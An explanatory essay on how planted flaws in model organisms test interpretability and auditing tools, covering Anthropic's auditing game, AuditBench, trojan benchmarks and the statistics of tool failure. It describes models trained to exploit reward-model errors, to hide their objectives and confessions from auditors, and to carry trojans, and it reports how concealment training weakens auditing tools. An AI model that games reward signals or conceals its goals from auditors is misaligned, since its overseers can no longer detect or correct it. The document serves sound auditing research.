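# What planted flaws can and cannot show about interpretability tools

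## How planted flaws are used to test interpretability tools

Interpretability research tries to work out what a neural network is doing by looking inside it. When a language model processes text, each layer uses the model's weights, which are numbers adjusted during training, to compute long lists of numbers called activations. People can't make sense of raw weights or activations, so interpretability tools turn them into something a person can read. Researchers hope to use these tools to audit models, which means checking them for hidden objectives, ideally before release. A hidden objective is a goal that shapes a model's behaviour and that the model does not disclose when asked.

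It is hard to find out how often an interpretability tool's readings are correct, because nobody knows the true cause of most of what a model does, so there is nothing to compare a reading with. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a tool that writes English descriptions of activations and tried it on a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit (*Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). One description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which anyone can see is not in the text. The descriptions also included the claim that the model was planning to end the second line on "rabbit", which can't be checked by reading the couplet. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, tested this claim indirectly by altering the activation so that it encoded a mouse. The rhyme changed roughly half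 the time. That is decent evidence, but it took a separate experiment to check a single claim.

### Supplying the answer in advance

Researchers usually get round this problem by creating the cause themselves. They train an unwanted behaviour, called a planted flaw, into a finished model, then give the model to investigators who do not know what the behaviour is. The model is called a model organism, a term borrowed from biology and used here for a model trained to show a particular behaviour so that researchers can study the behaviour or the tools for finding it. Because the researchers know what they planted, they can mark an investigator's answer right or wrong.

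In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, like flattery, show up in ordinary conversation, while others, like a secret geopolitical loyalty, show up only in particular contexts. Another planted flaw is the trojan, where a specific trigger in the input causes an unexpected output.

Auditors ultimately care about natural flaws, which arise from a model's ordinary training without anyone intending them. For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Spanish or Arabic to prompts written entirely in English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tool's descriptions referred to the foreign language well before the model produced any of it. They guessed that some of the training data paired translated prompts with untranslated responses, and later found such data. This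 gave them a known cause to check the tool against, but only after the investigation, and only because the cause happened to be in a recognisable batch of data.

Semi-natural flaws fall in between. They are unintended side effects of a deliberate change to training, so researchers choose the cause but not the resulting behaviour. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and encouragement of dangerous sports. Datasets like these sometimes produce much broader misbehaviour, such as recommending self-harm or expressing a desire to take over the world in answer to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. When Karvonen and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary chat data, only one of their six models showed it.

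### An auditing game from start to finish

The best-known test with a planted flaw is the auditing game in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). In an auditing game, investigators try to identify a planted flaw without being told what it is.

The flaw concerned reward models. Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the chatbot learns to give responses that a second model, the reward model, scores highly. The reward model has learned to imitate human judgements, but it can get them wrong. Anthropic invented 52 errors that reward models might make. One was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. Another was an aversion to advising users to see a doctor.

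The researchers first generated many documents about a fabricated University of Oxford paper that catalogued the 52 errors, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents so that it learned of the errors as facts about the world. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the errors in its answers to users, holding out the other five. The model went on to exploit those five as well, along with new errors that the researchers introduced only at test time.

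Adding chocolate to recipes and not mentioning doctors have nothing in common except that, according to the documents, reward models score both highly. This last result therefore suggests that the model had learned more than 47 separate habits, because those would not explain why it also showed the remaining five. The better explanation is that it had acquired a general tendency to do whatever it had learned that reward models score highly, which Anthropic calls reward-model sycophancy. Whether this tendency counts as an "objective" is debatable, but it was a single cause of dozens of odd behaviours and the researchers knew what it was, which is enough for the game.

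At that point the model would readily admit to seeking high scores, which would have made the flaw easy to find. So the researchers also trained it never to give the reasons for its behaviour, in part by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

Four teams then received the model, with an information barrier between them and the people who had trained it. The teams' access varied, and three could search a representative sample of the training data. After the teams had investigated the model freely, the organisers revealed one of the 52 behaviours and asked each team to identify the behaviour's root cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

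Three teams gave the correct answer, and the team that failed had no access to the training data. The successful teams chatted with the model and catalogued its quirks. They also wrote the openings of its replies to look like a private scratchpad, and the model sometimes continued by writing that it should avoid mentioning reward models. But each team's breakthrough was finding the small portion of training data that described the errors. After that, a team could read the list or ask the model what it knew about the subject.

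The fastest win took one researcher 90 minutes and relied on a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that learns to rewrite each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry, or feature, ideally corresponds to one concept, and a person or another model labels it from the passages on which it is most active. (*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes labelling as the slowest stage and a less reliable one, since a label that fits one body of text may not fit another.) The winning team gave the model a sentence about an AI "with potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the active features until one led to the documents about reward-model errors.

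When Anthropic tried the same sentence in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks training documents by similarity of meaning to a query, it worked just as well as the autoencoder. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems misbehaving, so the autoencoder may not have been extracting knowledge that the model was concealing, although it first looked that way. The autoencoder did better in a second comparison. Searching the data with the text of a chocolate omelette recipe returns recipes, whereas the features active while the model writes that recipe include some about reward-model errors. Switching those features on and off changed whether the chocolate appeared. The comparisons therefore show more value in using the autoencoder to link a behaviour to its cause than in using it for the search that won the game.

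Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from a comparison of four teams' performance, and notes that a real model's problems may not trace to a small, findable set of documents.

### The tools that investigators use

A black-box tool uses only a model's inputs and outputs. Examples include writing the start of the model's reply, as the teams did, and having the model generate the user's side of the conversation, where its training to keep a secret may not apply. A white-box tool reads or changes the model's activations or weights. Sparse autoencoders are one example, and four others recur in the experiments.

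The logit lens takes activations from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the final layer's activations into a next-word prediction. The resulting ranking of words gives a rough idea of what the model would produce if it stopped computing at that layer.

Activation steering changes the model's processing instead of reading it. Researchers record activations on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as prompts with honest and dishonest responses, and take the difference as a direction. They then add that direction to the activations while the model runs to try to make its answers more honest, for example.

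An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in plain language. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs on about a million examples, none of them from fine-tuned models, and then asked it about models with secrets. The weakness of activation oracles is overconfidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports a warning from the builders of one oracle that it frequently answers even when its confidence is low.

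A natural-language autoencoder, the tool behind the rabbit example, does not need to be given a question. One copy of the language model turns an activation $h$ into a short text, and a second copy turns the text back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Training reduces the squared distance $\|h-\hat{h}\|^2$. The idea is that the text must carry information about the activation if the second copy can rebuild the activation from it, but the training objective does not require each sentence of the text to be true.

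### Ways of planting a behaviour

How researchers put a flaw in affects how hard it is to find, so the main methods are worth keeping apart.

Training on demonstrations means showing the model examples of the behaviour. For each behaviour in *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues used 3,000 conversations in which an assistant displayed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the model would otherwise act normally. Training on synthetic documents means giving the model text that describes the behaviour. *AuditBench* used 40,000 generated documents reporting fictional evaluations in which an AI named PRISM-4 had displayed the behaviour. The researchers then told the model in its instructions that it was PRISM-4, and it displayed the behaviour too.

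Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the common form of preference training, uses prompts that each come with a better and a worse response, and trains the model to make the better one more probable relative to the worse. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) used DPO to rebuild Anthropic's reward-model sycophant on Llama 3.3 70B, a model with publicly available weights. The researchers sampled several responses to each prompt, counted how many of the fictional errors each response exploited, and paired the highest-scoring responses with the lowest. The resulting model also exploited errors that the researchers had held out. Training only on demonstrations, using the high-scoring responses, generalised worse, so the choice of method evidently matters when the aim is to plant something like a goal rather than a collection of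 habits.

Models usually need separate training to conceal a planted flaw. For the replication, the researchers used an automated interrogator to try to extract confessions, and used DPO to favour responses that concealed the flaw over responses that revealed it. Confessions fell to nearly zero, as did the success rate of two black-box techniques that had worked on Anthropic's original model. One of these, prompting the model to narrate the assistant's behaviour in the third person, had revealed reward-model information in 11.4% of samples from the original. A tool could therefore pass on one of these model organisms and fail on the other, even though they nominally have the same flaw.

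### Measuring what a tool adds

An investigator who has a tool may succeed for reasons unrelated to it. The relevant measure is therefore uplift, which is how much better an investigator does with the tool than without it. There are too few human teams to repeat a test many times, so recent studies use AI agents as investigators. The agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* solved Anthropic's game 13% of the time, or 42% when an outer loop pooled the findings of many runs.

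*AuditBench* measures uplift directly. Sheshadri and colleagues start with a baseline agent that can only chat with the target, then add one tool at a time, running the agent 16 times on each model. The agent makes ten guesses per run and succeeds if any of them is right, which is a fairly generous standard. The baseline agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Adding a black-box tool that generates many varied text-completion prompts raised this to 58.0%, an uplift of 22.5 percentage points. Steering towards honesty lowered success from the baseline to 22.3%, so an extra tool can evidently mislead an investigator or waste its effort.

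Anthropic reports testing natural-language autoencoders on its reward-model sycophant, using an agent that had no access to the training data. The human team had failed under the same condition. The agent found the root cause in 12% to 15% of runs with the tool and in under 3% without it, even when it had other interpretability tools.

Many tests also give the investigator a reference model, usually the same model before the flaw was added. Comparing the two is called model diffing. The investigator runs one prompt through both models, subtracts one set of activations from the other, and interprets the difference, which should reflect the extra training more than the prompt. When Karvonen and colleagues gave such differences to their oracle, it could identify that a model had been trained on risky financial advice, even though the prompt was innocuous. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences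 with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on models that hint at a secret word but never state it, and recovered the word for most of them.

Diffing is very well suited to planted flaws, so tests on them may overstate how well it works on natural ones. The models before and after planting differ in little except the flaw, and narrow fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on data concentrated on one behaviour) can leave unusually easy-to-read traces. With a natural flaw, an earlier checkpoint may exist for comparison, but the difference will also include everything else the model has learned since.

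Investigators in most of these games also know that there is a flaw to find. Anthropic later removed that hint in a blind test with five models. It had trained three of them to sabotage work inside the company, and the other two were benign. A human auditor, working with an automated agent, had to predict which were which. Without the benign models, an auditor could have scored perfectly by flagging every model.

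None of this yet shows that planted flaws resemble real ones. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* proposes building model organisms whose training resembles a plausible way the real problem could arise, so that their internal representations will roughly match too. It is reasonable to hope this works, but it isn't established, and most planted flaws do not come from training of that kind. It therefore remains an open question how much a pass or fail on a planted flaw shows about whether a tool would find a real hidden goal. One might think that missing an easy planted flaw should count heavily against a tool while finding one should count for little, or that a good record across many different planted flaws should count for more than finding a single easy one.

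## The case that failure tells us more than success

Suppose a tool helps an investigator find an easy planted flaw. A good tool would do that, but so would plenty of mediocre ones, so the result does little to separate them. If the tool misses the flaw, it is hard to see how it would cope with a real hidden objective, which could be much subtler. In steps, the argument runs:

1. A tool able to find natural flaws would almost certainly find this planted flaw. (This is the easier-target assumption.)
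2. A tool unable to find natural flaws would often find this planted flaw anyway, because the flaw is easy, but would also miss it fairly often.
3. So missing the planted flaw is strong evidence that a tool cannot find natural flaws, while finding it is only weak evidence that the tool can.

Only the claim about failure depends on the easier-target assumption, which is that capable tools almost never miss a planted flaw. Without that assumption, missing the flaw would not mean much. Finding the flaw means little either way, because incapable tools often find it too. So someone who doubts the assumption, perhaps because planting a flaw may leave traces unlike those of ordinary training, can reject the claim about failure and still agree that an easy success proves little.

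### The argument in Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a test result should change a belief. Let G be the hypothesis that the tool would find a natural hidden objective. In odds form, the rule is

$$\frac{P(G\mid \text{result})}{P(\text{not }G\mid \text{result})}=\frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not }G)}\times\frac{P(\text{result}\mid G)}{P(\text{result}\mid \text{not }G)}.$$

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if G is true divided by its probability if G is false. A ratio near 1 barely changes the belief.

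Suppose an auditor starts 30% confident in G, and a capable tool would find an easy planted flaw with probability 0.95 and an incapable one with probability 0.70. For a hard planted flaw, suppose the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.02.

| Planted flaw | Result | Likelihood ratio | Confidence in G afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Found | 0.95 / 0.70 ≈ 1.36 | 37% |
| Easy | Missed | 0.05 / 0.30 ≈ 0.17 | 7% |
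| Hard | Found | 0.30 / 0.02 = 15 | 87% |
| Hard | Missed | 0.70 / 0.98 ≈ 0.71 | 23% |

Failing to find an easy planted flaw changes an auditor's view of a tool much more than finding it does, but the reverse is true for a hard flaw. So whether failure tells us more than success depends on how hard the flaw is to find.

This is because the less expected result must change the auditor's confidence more. Before the easy test, the auditor expects the tool to find the flaw 77.5% of the time (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.70). Success would raise the auditor's confidence from 30% to 36.8%, while failure, expected 22.5% of the time, would lower it to 6.7%. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average to 30%, as they must, because planning a test can't by itself make anyone more or less confident on average. Before the hard test, the auditor expects success only about 10% of the time, so success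 would change the auditor's confidence more than failure would.

The numbers are illustrative. To measure them, researchers would need a collection of tools already known to succeed or fail on natural hidden objectives, which they lack. The choice of numbers matters because both of the large shifts in the table depend on a small probability. The fall to 7% assumes that capable tools miss the easy flaw only 5% of the time. If they missed it 25% of the time, a miss would lower confidence only to 26%. Similarly, if incapable tools found the hard flaw 10% of the time instead of 2%, a success would raise confidence to 56% rather than 87%.

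The claim that easy successes prove little is easier to defend. However good capable tools are, the likelihood ratio for finding the easy flaw can't exceed 1/0.70, so a success can't raise the auditor's confidence that the tool is capable above 38%. The claim requires only that incapable tools often pass, and there is a real example. Semantic search matched the winning sparse autoencoder in Anthropic's auditing game, but it doesn't look inside the model, so nobody would take its success as a sign that it can read a model's goals.

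### What repeated runs add

A single miss could be bad luck, particularly when the investigator is an AI agent that takes a different route each time. Repeating the test deals with this. If the true success rate on a given flaw is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of no success in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the success rate,

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

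*AuditBench* uses 16 runs per model. If all 16 fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 17%, at 95% confidence. After a single failed run, the bound is 95%, which rules out almost nothing. It takes 59 failures in a row to bring the bound below 5%.

An upper bound of 17% on a tool's success rate does not rule out a useful tool. Anthropic's natural-language autoencoder, for instance, raised its agent's success rate to only 12% to 15%. A tool with that success rate would fail in all 16 runs between 7% and 13% of the time. A researcher who saw those 16 failures might well discard the tool, even though its true success rate was several times the baseline.

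Repeated runs also tell us only about the flaw being tested. If an agent fails 16 times to discover that a model flatters its users, we learn that the agent rarely finds flattery in that model, but nothing directly about how often it would discover a secret geopolitical loyalty in another. Nor are the runs 16 separate pieces of evidence about G, because whatever makes a flaw easy to find on the first run makes it easy on all the others. Multiplying together 16 likelihood ratios of 1.36 would wrongly take the auditor from 30% to 98% confidence because of one easy flaw. The auditor can instead use the runs to determine whether the tool finds this flaw reliably, then apply Bayes' rule once to that result.

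### False alarms on clean models

"Finding" a flaw has so far meant naming it correctly, but many tools produce something less definite, such as a score or a list of features with worrying labels. A tool that produced worrying output for every model would appear to catch every planted flaw, so researchers also have to run tools on clean models and count the false alarms.

For example, suppose half the models that an auditor checks have a flaw, and a tool flags 90% of those. If it also flags 80% of the clean models, a flag raises the probability of a flaw from 50% to only 53%. If it instead flags 5% of the clean models, a flag raises the probability to 95%, even though the hit rate is the same. The false-alarm rate matters even more when flaws are rarer. If only one model in 20 has a flaw, even the tool with the 5% false-alarm rate will flag slightly more clean models than flawed ones.

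Having few clean models limits this check, just as having few runs limits the other. By the formula above, an auditor who correctly cleared both benign models in Anthropic's blind test could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 78%.

Asking investigators to name the flaw reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *AuditBench* allows ten guesses per run, so an agent that always guessed flattery and nine other familiar chatbot faults would be right about some of the models without having learned anything from them. Researchers could check for this by running the agent on clean models and counting how often its guesses match each planted behaviour. In terms of the worked example, lucky guesses and false alarms both raise the probability that an incapable tool passes, which brings the likelihood ratio of a success closer to 1.

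### Sanity checks for saliency maps

The idea that a test can show that a tool fails, but not that it works, is older than auditing games. Researchers first applied it to tools for image classifiers, which are networks that sort photographs into categories. Few people would use these tools to audit a language model, so the results are mostly of historical interest, but the reasoning is the same.

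Many of the tools produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to the classification. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the top layer and working down, and compared the maps before and after. In another, they trained a network to memorise shuffled image labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

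Guided backpropagation failed. It measures how sensitive the output is to each pixel, ignoring negative influences along the way, and its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the researchers had destroyed. The maps of guided Grad-CAM, which builds on it, also stayed the same. Plain gradients, which measure the same sensitivity without ignoring negative influences, passed, and so did ordinary Grad-CAM, which highlights broader regions.

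People had found the failing maps convincing because the maps traced the object's outline. Adebayo and colleagues showed that a simple edge detector, which involves no trained network, produces very similar pictures. The randomised network serves as the clean model here. It has learned nothing, so a map that shows the object as crisply for this network as for a trained one is a false alarm.

The researchers drew a firm conclusion only from failed tests. If a method ignores something the task depends on, they wrote, "we can safely reject the method". They presented the tests as checks to run before using a method, and did not claim that a method that passes gives correct explanations.

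If a map stays the same when the weights change, it can't contain information about the weights, whichever targets are easier. This is stronger evidence against a tool than missing a planted flaw, because a tool that misses a planted flaw may still read much of the model correctly and just be unable to read that flaw.

Even so, the result depended on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained more than one object, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to classify them by only one of the objects. On these images, guided backpropagation produced different maps for trained and random networks, so it passed the check, as plain gradients did. The paper concludes that the check, when done carefully, is a "necessary condition" that may be too weak to separate the many existing methods. This supports the claim that success tells us little,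 but it complicates the claim that failure tells us more. A researcher who rejected guided backpropagation after the first experiment would have rejected a method that passes a fairer version of the same test.

### Stark and subtle anomalies

Researchers in this field first planted flaws by training image classifiers to be abnormal in known ways. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) designed their tests to be easy, so they "cannot draw strong conclusions when methods pass them", but they consider a failure "strong evidence" that a method is not sensitive enough.

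They compared 24 anomalous networks with 12 normal ones, which differed from each other only in the random seed used for training. Ten of the anomalous networks had what they called stark anomalies. These came from training on noisy images, on images in altered artistic styles, or on images that an adversary had modified. Most of these networks were noticeably less accurate on ordinary photographs. The other 14 had subtle anomalies, which affected a narrower set of images:

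- Six had trojans.
- Four had learned from images with the number of the correct category printed in a corner, so that they could rely on the number instead of the picture.
- One had learned from images with blurred faces.
- Three had never seen any images of one category, such as backpacks.

For each method, Denain and Steinhardt took the picture $z$ that it produced from an anomalous network and the pictures $z_1,\dots,z_n$ that it produced from the normal networks, and computed an anomaly score,

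$$A=\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i d(z,z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i,z_j)},$$

where $d$ measures how different two pictures look. The numerator is the average distance from the anomalous network's picture to the normal ones, and the denominator is the average distance among the normal ones. They averaged the score over 50 photographs and counted a network as detected if it scored higher than all 12 normal networks. This rule controls false alarms: if another normal network came along, its chance of having the highest score of the 13 would be roughly 1 in 13.

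Four of the five methods produce saliency maps. One of these, integrated gradients, adds up gradients as the image changes gradually from a blank one into the real one. The fifth, caricatures, constructs an image that exaggerates what a layer of the network responds to. Each method detected the following number of networks.

| Method | Stark (of 10) | Trojan (of 6) | Printed number (of 4) | Blurred faces (of 1) | Missing category (of 3) |
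|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 9 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 10 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Caricatures | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

We learn very little from the successes on stark anomalies. Measuring accuracy would have revealed that something was wrong with most of these networks, so the tools added little. Guided backpropagation detected nine of the ten, even though Adebayo and colleagues had found that its maps for similar images were insensitive to the network's weights.

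The failures are more telling than the successes because the test conditions favoured the tools. Denain and Steinhardt point out that normal networks in the real world vary in much more than their random seed, which would make an anomaly harder to pick out, and that half of their trojans involved tampering with 30% to 50% of the training data. Even so, none of the five methods flagged a network that had never seen a backpack, though it gets every picture of a backpack wrong. Guided backpropagation did catch one of the three missing-category networks, but only under two other measures of distance between pictures.

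These are good reasons to think the test was set up to be easy for the tools, but a capable tool would be almost certain to pass only if the network also contained something for it to detect. Denain and Steinhardt suggest that removing a category barely changes the features a network learns, because most features serve many categories. If so, caricatures had little to detect, and their failure is less surprising than the size of the behavioural error makes it seem.

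The researchers also tested whether the methods could pick out the images on which a network misbehaves. They mixed 40 normal images with 40 that set off the abnormal behaviour, and calculated how often a random abnormal image got a higher anomaly score than a random normal one. Guessing would give 50%. On the trojans, all four saliency methods scored 94% or more. Yet integrated gradients had detected only one of the six trojaned networks from ordinary photographs. It worked very well once somebody had supplied images containing the trigger, which is what an auditor would be looking for.

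### Searching for trojans

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) turned the search for triggers into a test with human judges. They planted 12 trojans in a standard image classifier that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Four of the triggers were small pictures pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face that made the network answer "bullfrog". Another four were styles applied to the whole photograph, such as the texture of jelly beans. The remaining four were objects already in the scene, such as a fork, which made the network answer "cicada".

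Saliency methods need an image to work on, so the researchers gave 16 of them images that already contained one of the pasted pictures, and measured how closely each map matched the picture's location. Fifteen of the 16 failed to beat an edge detector consistently, even though the task should have been easy because the pasted picture had caused the wrong answer. Only occlusion, which covers up parts of the image in turn and records how the output changes, did so. Five others did somewhat better than the edge detector on average.

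On the project's web page, Casper and colleagues add that these results don't necessarily make the methods useless. Denain and Steinhardt's results partly support this. Three of the methods that failed to beat the edge detector consistently (integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM) separated triggered images from normal ones almost perfectly when Denain and Steinhardt compared their maps with those from clean networks. The maps evidently contained information about trojans that someone looking at a single map could easily miss. The two studies planted their trojans differently, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a failure can come from how people use a tool as much as from the tool itself.

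The main part of the benchmark covered feature synthesis, which constructs images from scratch to provoke a chosen output. Given the cicada category, a good method should construct something that looks like a fork. Casper and colleagues tested nine methods. For each method, 100 people looked at its ten best images for every trojan and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

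TABOR, a method from security research for reconstructing triggers, showed no convincing success. Neither did two of the four versions of feature visualisation, which constructs an image that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Versions that targeted neurons inside the network did worse than those that targeted the output for the wrong category. The three strongest methods all generate images designed to fool the network, or use such images to search for natural ones that also fool it. Casper, who led the work on the benchmark, had also helped to develop all three. With each of them, the judges found the right answer at most half the time on average. Pooling the images from all nine methods gave the best results overall, though not by a statistically significant margin.

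The best score on the benchmark was 49%, which means about 42% of judges could identify the trojan if the rest guessed. The average also obscures a large difference between trojans, because no method helped people identify the four style trojans. If people were only guessing on those, a score of 49% over all 12 implies about 67% on the other eight.

Some of the misses were probably the judges' fault. Casper told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2023 that one method's images for the fork trojan looked like spaghetti in front of grey stripes that resembled the prongs of a fork. People chose "bowl", but Casper thought he would have chosen "fork" because he knew that stripes often matter in such images. The judges had no training in how the methods worked, so he regarded the scores as "a probable floor".

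Casper and colleagues are also more cautious about failure than Denain and Steinhardt. They accept that trojans may be much easier to find than real bugs, because planting one creates a strong association between trigger and response. But they say it isn't clear how much failing the benchmark should count against a tool, since the benchmark consists of 12 trojans and multiple-choice questions.

Another reason for caution is that the strength of the association did not predict which trojans people could find. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) lists how often each trigger worked. The style triggers succeeded on 82% to 100% of images, and nobody found them. The object triggers, such as the fork, succeeded on only 31% to 43%, and several methods revealed them. So a flaw can have a reliable effect and still be hard to find. By the reasoning in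 the worked example, missing a style trojan is therefore weak evidence against a tool, and a tool that found one would deserve a lot of credit.

The 2024 report describes a competition to beat the 49% record and to identify four more object triggers that the organisers kept secret. It calls the use of trojans "a basic sanity check" and acknowledges that not all bugs in real networks are likely to resemble trojans. One entry beat the record. Two of the five entries identified all four secret triggers, which were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Another two identified three, and the last identified one. As before, no one succeeded with the style trojans.

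Both entries that identified all four secret triggers compared the trojaned network with a clean one. One ranked concepts by how much more the trojaned network responded to them than the clean network did. The other trained an image generator to produce triggers and looked at how the two networks' predictions differed. None of the other three entries describes such a comparison. Five entries are too few to show that the comparison explains their success, but it is an obvious advantage. As with model diffing, an auditor looking for a natural flaw would not have that advantage to the same degree.

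## The case that success also counts when the planted flaws are varied

All 12 trojans in Casper and colleagues' benchmark were in the same image classifier, so a tool that found every one might only have exploited a peculiarity of that classifier. Researchers can guard against this by planting different behaviours, planting them in different ways, and training some models harder than others to hide them. If a tool keeps succeeding, its success is difficult to attribute to one convenient feature of the test.

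One clear success can show that a tool is able to extract some relevant information from a model. It says less about whether the tool would find natural hidden objectives, and finding one easy flaw couldn't raise the auditor's confidence in that above 38%.

For example, one behaviour in *AuditBench* is scepticism about AI regulation, which appears only when a user discusses specific legislation. Sheshadri and colleagues built an agent that found this behaviour in one model in 1 of 16 runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 8 of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, so the agent asked about AI policy until the bias appeared. With an activation oracle, it succeeded in 14 of 16 runs, which is very unlikely to be luck. The researchers had tuned their tools on a set of models that included this one, but tuning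 can't make a tool extract information about regulation that isn't in the activations.

Two black-box tools did slightly better, finding the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs. White-box tools can evidently help expose this flaw, but an auditor could have found it without them.

### Why variety makes success more informative

Successes on similar flaws mostly provide the same evidence. If an incapable tool's chance of finding one easy flaw didn't depend on whether it had found the others, the auditor could multiply the likelihood ratios from the worked example, and finding all 14 flaws would raise the auditor's confidence from 30% to 97%.

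But an incapable tool may have a shortcut. Perhaps every planted flaw leaves the same easily read trace, and a tool that picks up the trace finds them all. Let $s$ be the probability that an incapable tool has such a shortcut, and suppose the shortcut makes it as successful as a capable tool, which finds each flaw with probability $c$. Without the shortcut, it finds each flaw with a lower probability $r$. If the flaws are otherwise independent, the likelihood ratio for finding all $n$ of them is

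$$\frac{P(\text{all found}\mid G)}{P(\text{all found}\mid \text{not }G)}=\frac{c^n}{s\,c^n+(1-s)\,r^n},$$

which approaches $1/s$ as $n$ grows. If $s$ is 0.3, no number of successes can take the auditor above 59%. If $s$ is 0.1, the limit is 81%.

Adding more flaws of the same kind therefore soon stops helping, while varying the flaws lowers $s$ and raises the limit. Varying the behaviours rules out shortcuts that depend on a topic, and varying the planting method rules out shortcuts that depend on the format of the training data. Varying the concealment training rules out tools that merely get a model to confess. A long record of successes is worth more when the researchers have ruled out more of these shortcuts.

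### The design of AuditBench

*AuditBench* is the fullest attempt to vary the planted flaws in language models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two planting methods and two kinds of concealment training. Half the models learned their behaviour from demonstrations and half from documents that described it.

Many of the models would then admit to the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues report that in the first release of the benchmark, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before any concealment training, and demonstration-trained models on about 9%. To suppress the confessions, the researchers had one model try to extract them from another model playing PRISM-4. A third model then rewrote the confessions as innocuous answers.

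The weaker concealment training uses supervised fine-tuning to teach the target to imitate the rewritten answers. The stronger kind, Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), also uses the original confessions as examples of what not to say. In the first release, KTO cut the confession rate to about 2% for document-trained models and 1% for demonstration-trained ones.

The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Besides the default agent, which can only chat with the target, there are 12 configurations that each add a tool:

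- Four are black-box tools. The agent can write the start of the target's reply, have the target write the user's messages, have it continue raw text, or read the results of Petri, an open-source agent that puts a model through a set of test scenarios.
- Three are scaffolded versions of the first three, in which a second model writes up to 100 varied inputs at a time.
- Five are white-box tools: a sparse autoencoder, the logit lens, an activation oracle, steering towards honesty and steering towards confession.

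Running each of the 13 configurations 16 times per model gives 11,648 investigations. Another language model judges whether any of the agent's ten guesses matches the planted behaviour.

### What happened on harder models

The scaffolded tools did best overall. Text completion scored 58.0%, having the target write user messages scored 53.2%, and writing the start of the target's replies scored 51.6%, compared with 35.5% for the default agent. The plain versions of the same three tools scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, so they did not improve on the default agent until a second model took over writing varied inputs.

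These overall figures average over models that varied widely in difficulty. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with weaker concealment training, but in 22.2% on demonstration-trained models with stronger concealment training. The difference in difficulty also affected the white-box tools and the best black-box tool differently.

| Planting method | Concealment training | White-box tools compared with default agent | Success with scaffolded text completion |
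|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | 6.7 points higher | 86.6% |
| Documents | Stronger | 3.5 points lower | 82.6% |
| Demonstrations | Weaker | Within 1 point | About 31% on average over both kinds of demonstration-trained model |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | 3.8 points lower | As above |

The 31% is not a published figure but follows from the others, because the four groups contain equal numbers of models.

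On the easiest group, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. A benchmark containing only this group would still have seemed varied, because it would have covered all 14 behaviours, and researchers would have concluded that white-box tools help. On demonstration-trained models with the same concealment training, the benefit almost vanished, and on models with the stronger concealment training, the tools did more harm than good on average. Success on the easy planted flaws did not carry over even to harder planted flaws, so there seems little reason to expect it to carry over to natural ones.

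It is less clear why concealment training, which targets what a model says, would interfere with tools that read its activations. Part of the reason may be that these tools take activations from generic prompts that ask the model about itself, where concealment training would have the most effect. Sheshadri and colleagues also tuned the tools on 12 models that all had the weaker concealment training, so better settings might recover some of the loss. The agent can also fail to use good evidence that a tool produces.

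The results for scaffolded text completion show why it is useful to vary the planting method. Stronger concealment training barely lowered the tool's success rate, but the rate was less than half as high on demonstration-trained models as on document-trained ones. A document-trained model learned its behaviour from raw text, so when the tool prompts it with raw text, it tends to reproduce something like its training documents. This looks very much like the kind of shortcut that $s$ represents. The tool would be useful if a real flaw had come from documents, but its overall success rate of 58.0% depends on how many document-trained models the researchers included.

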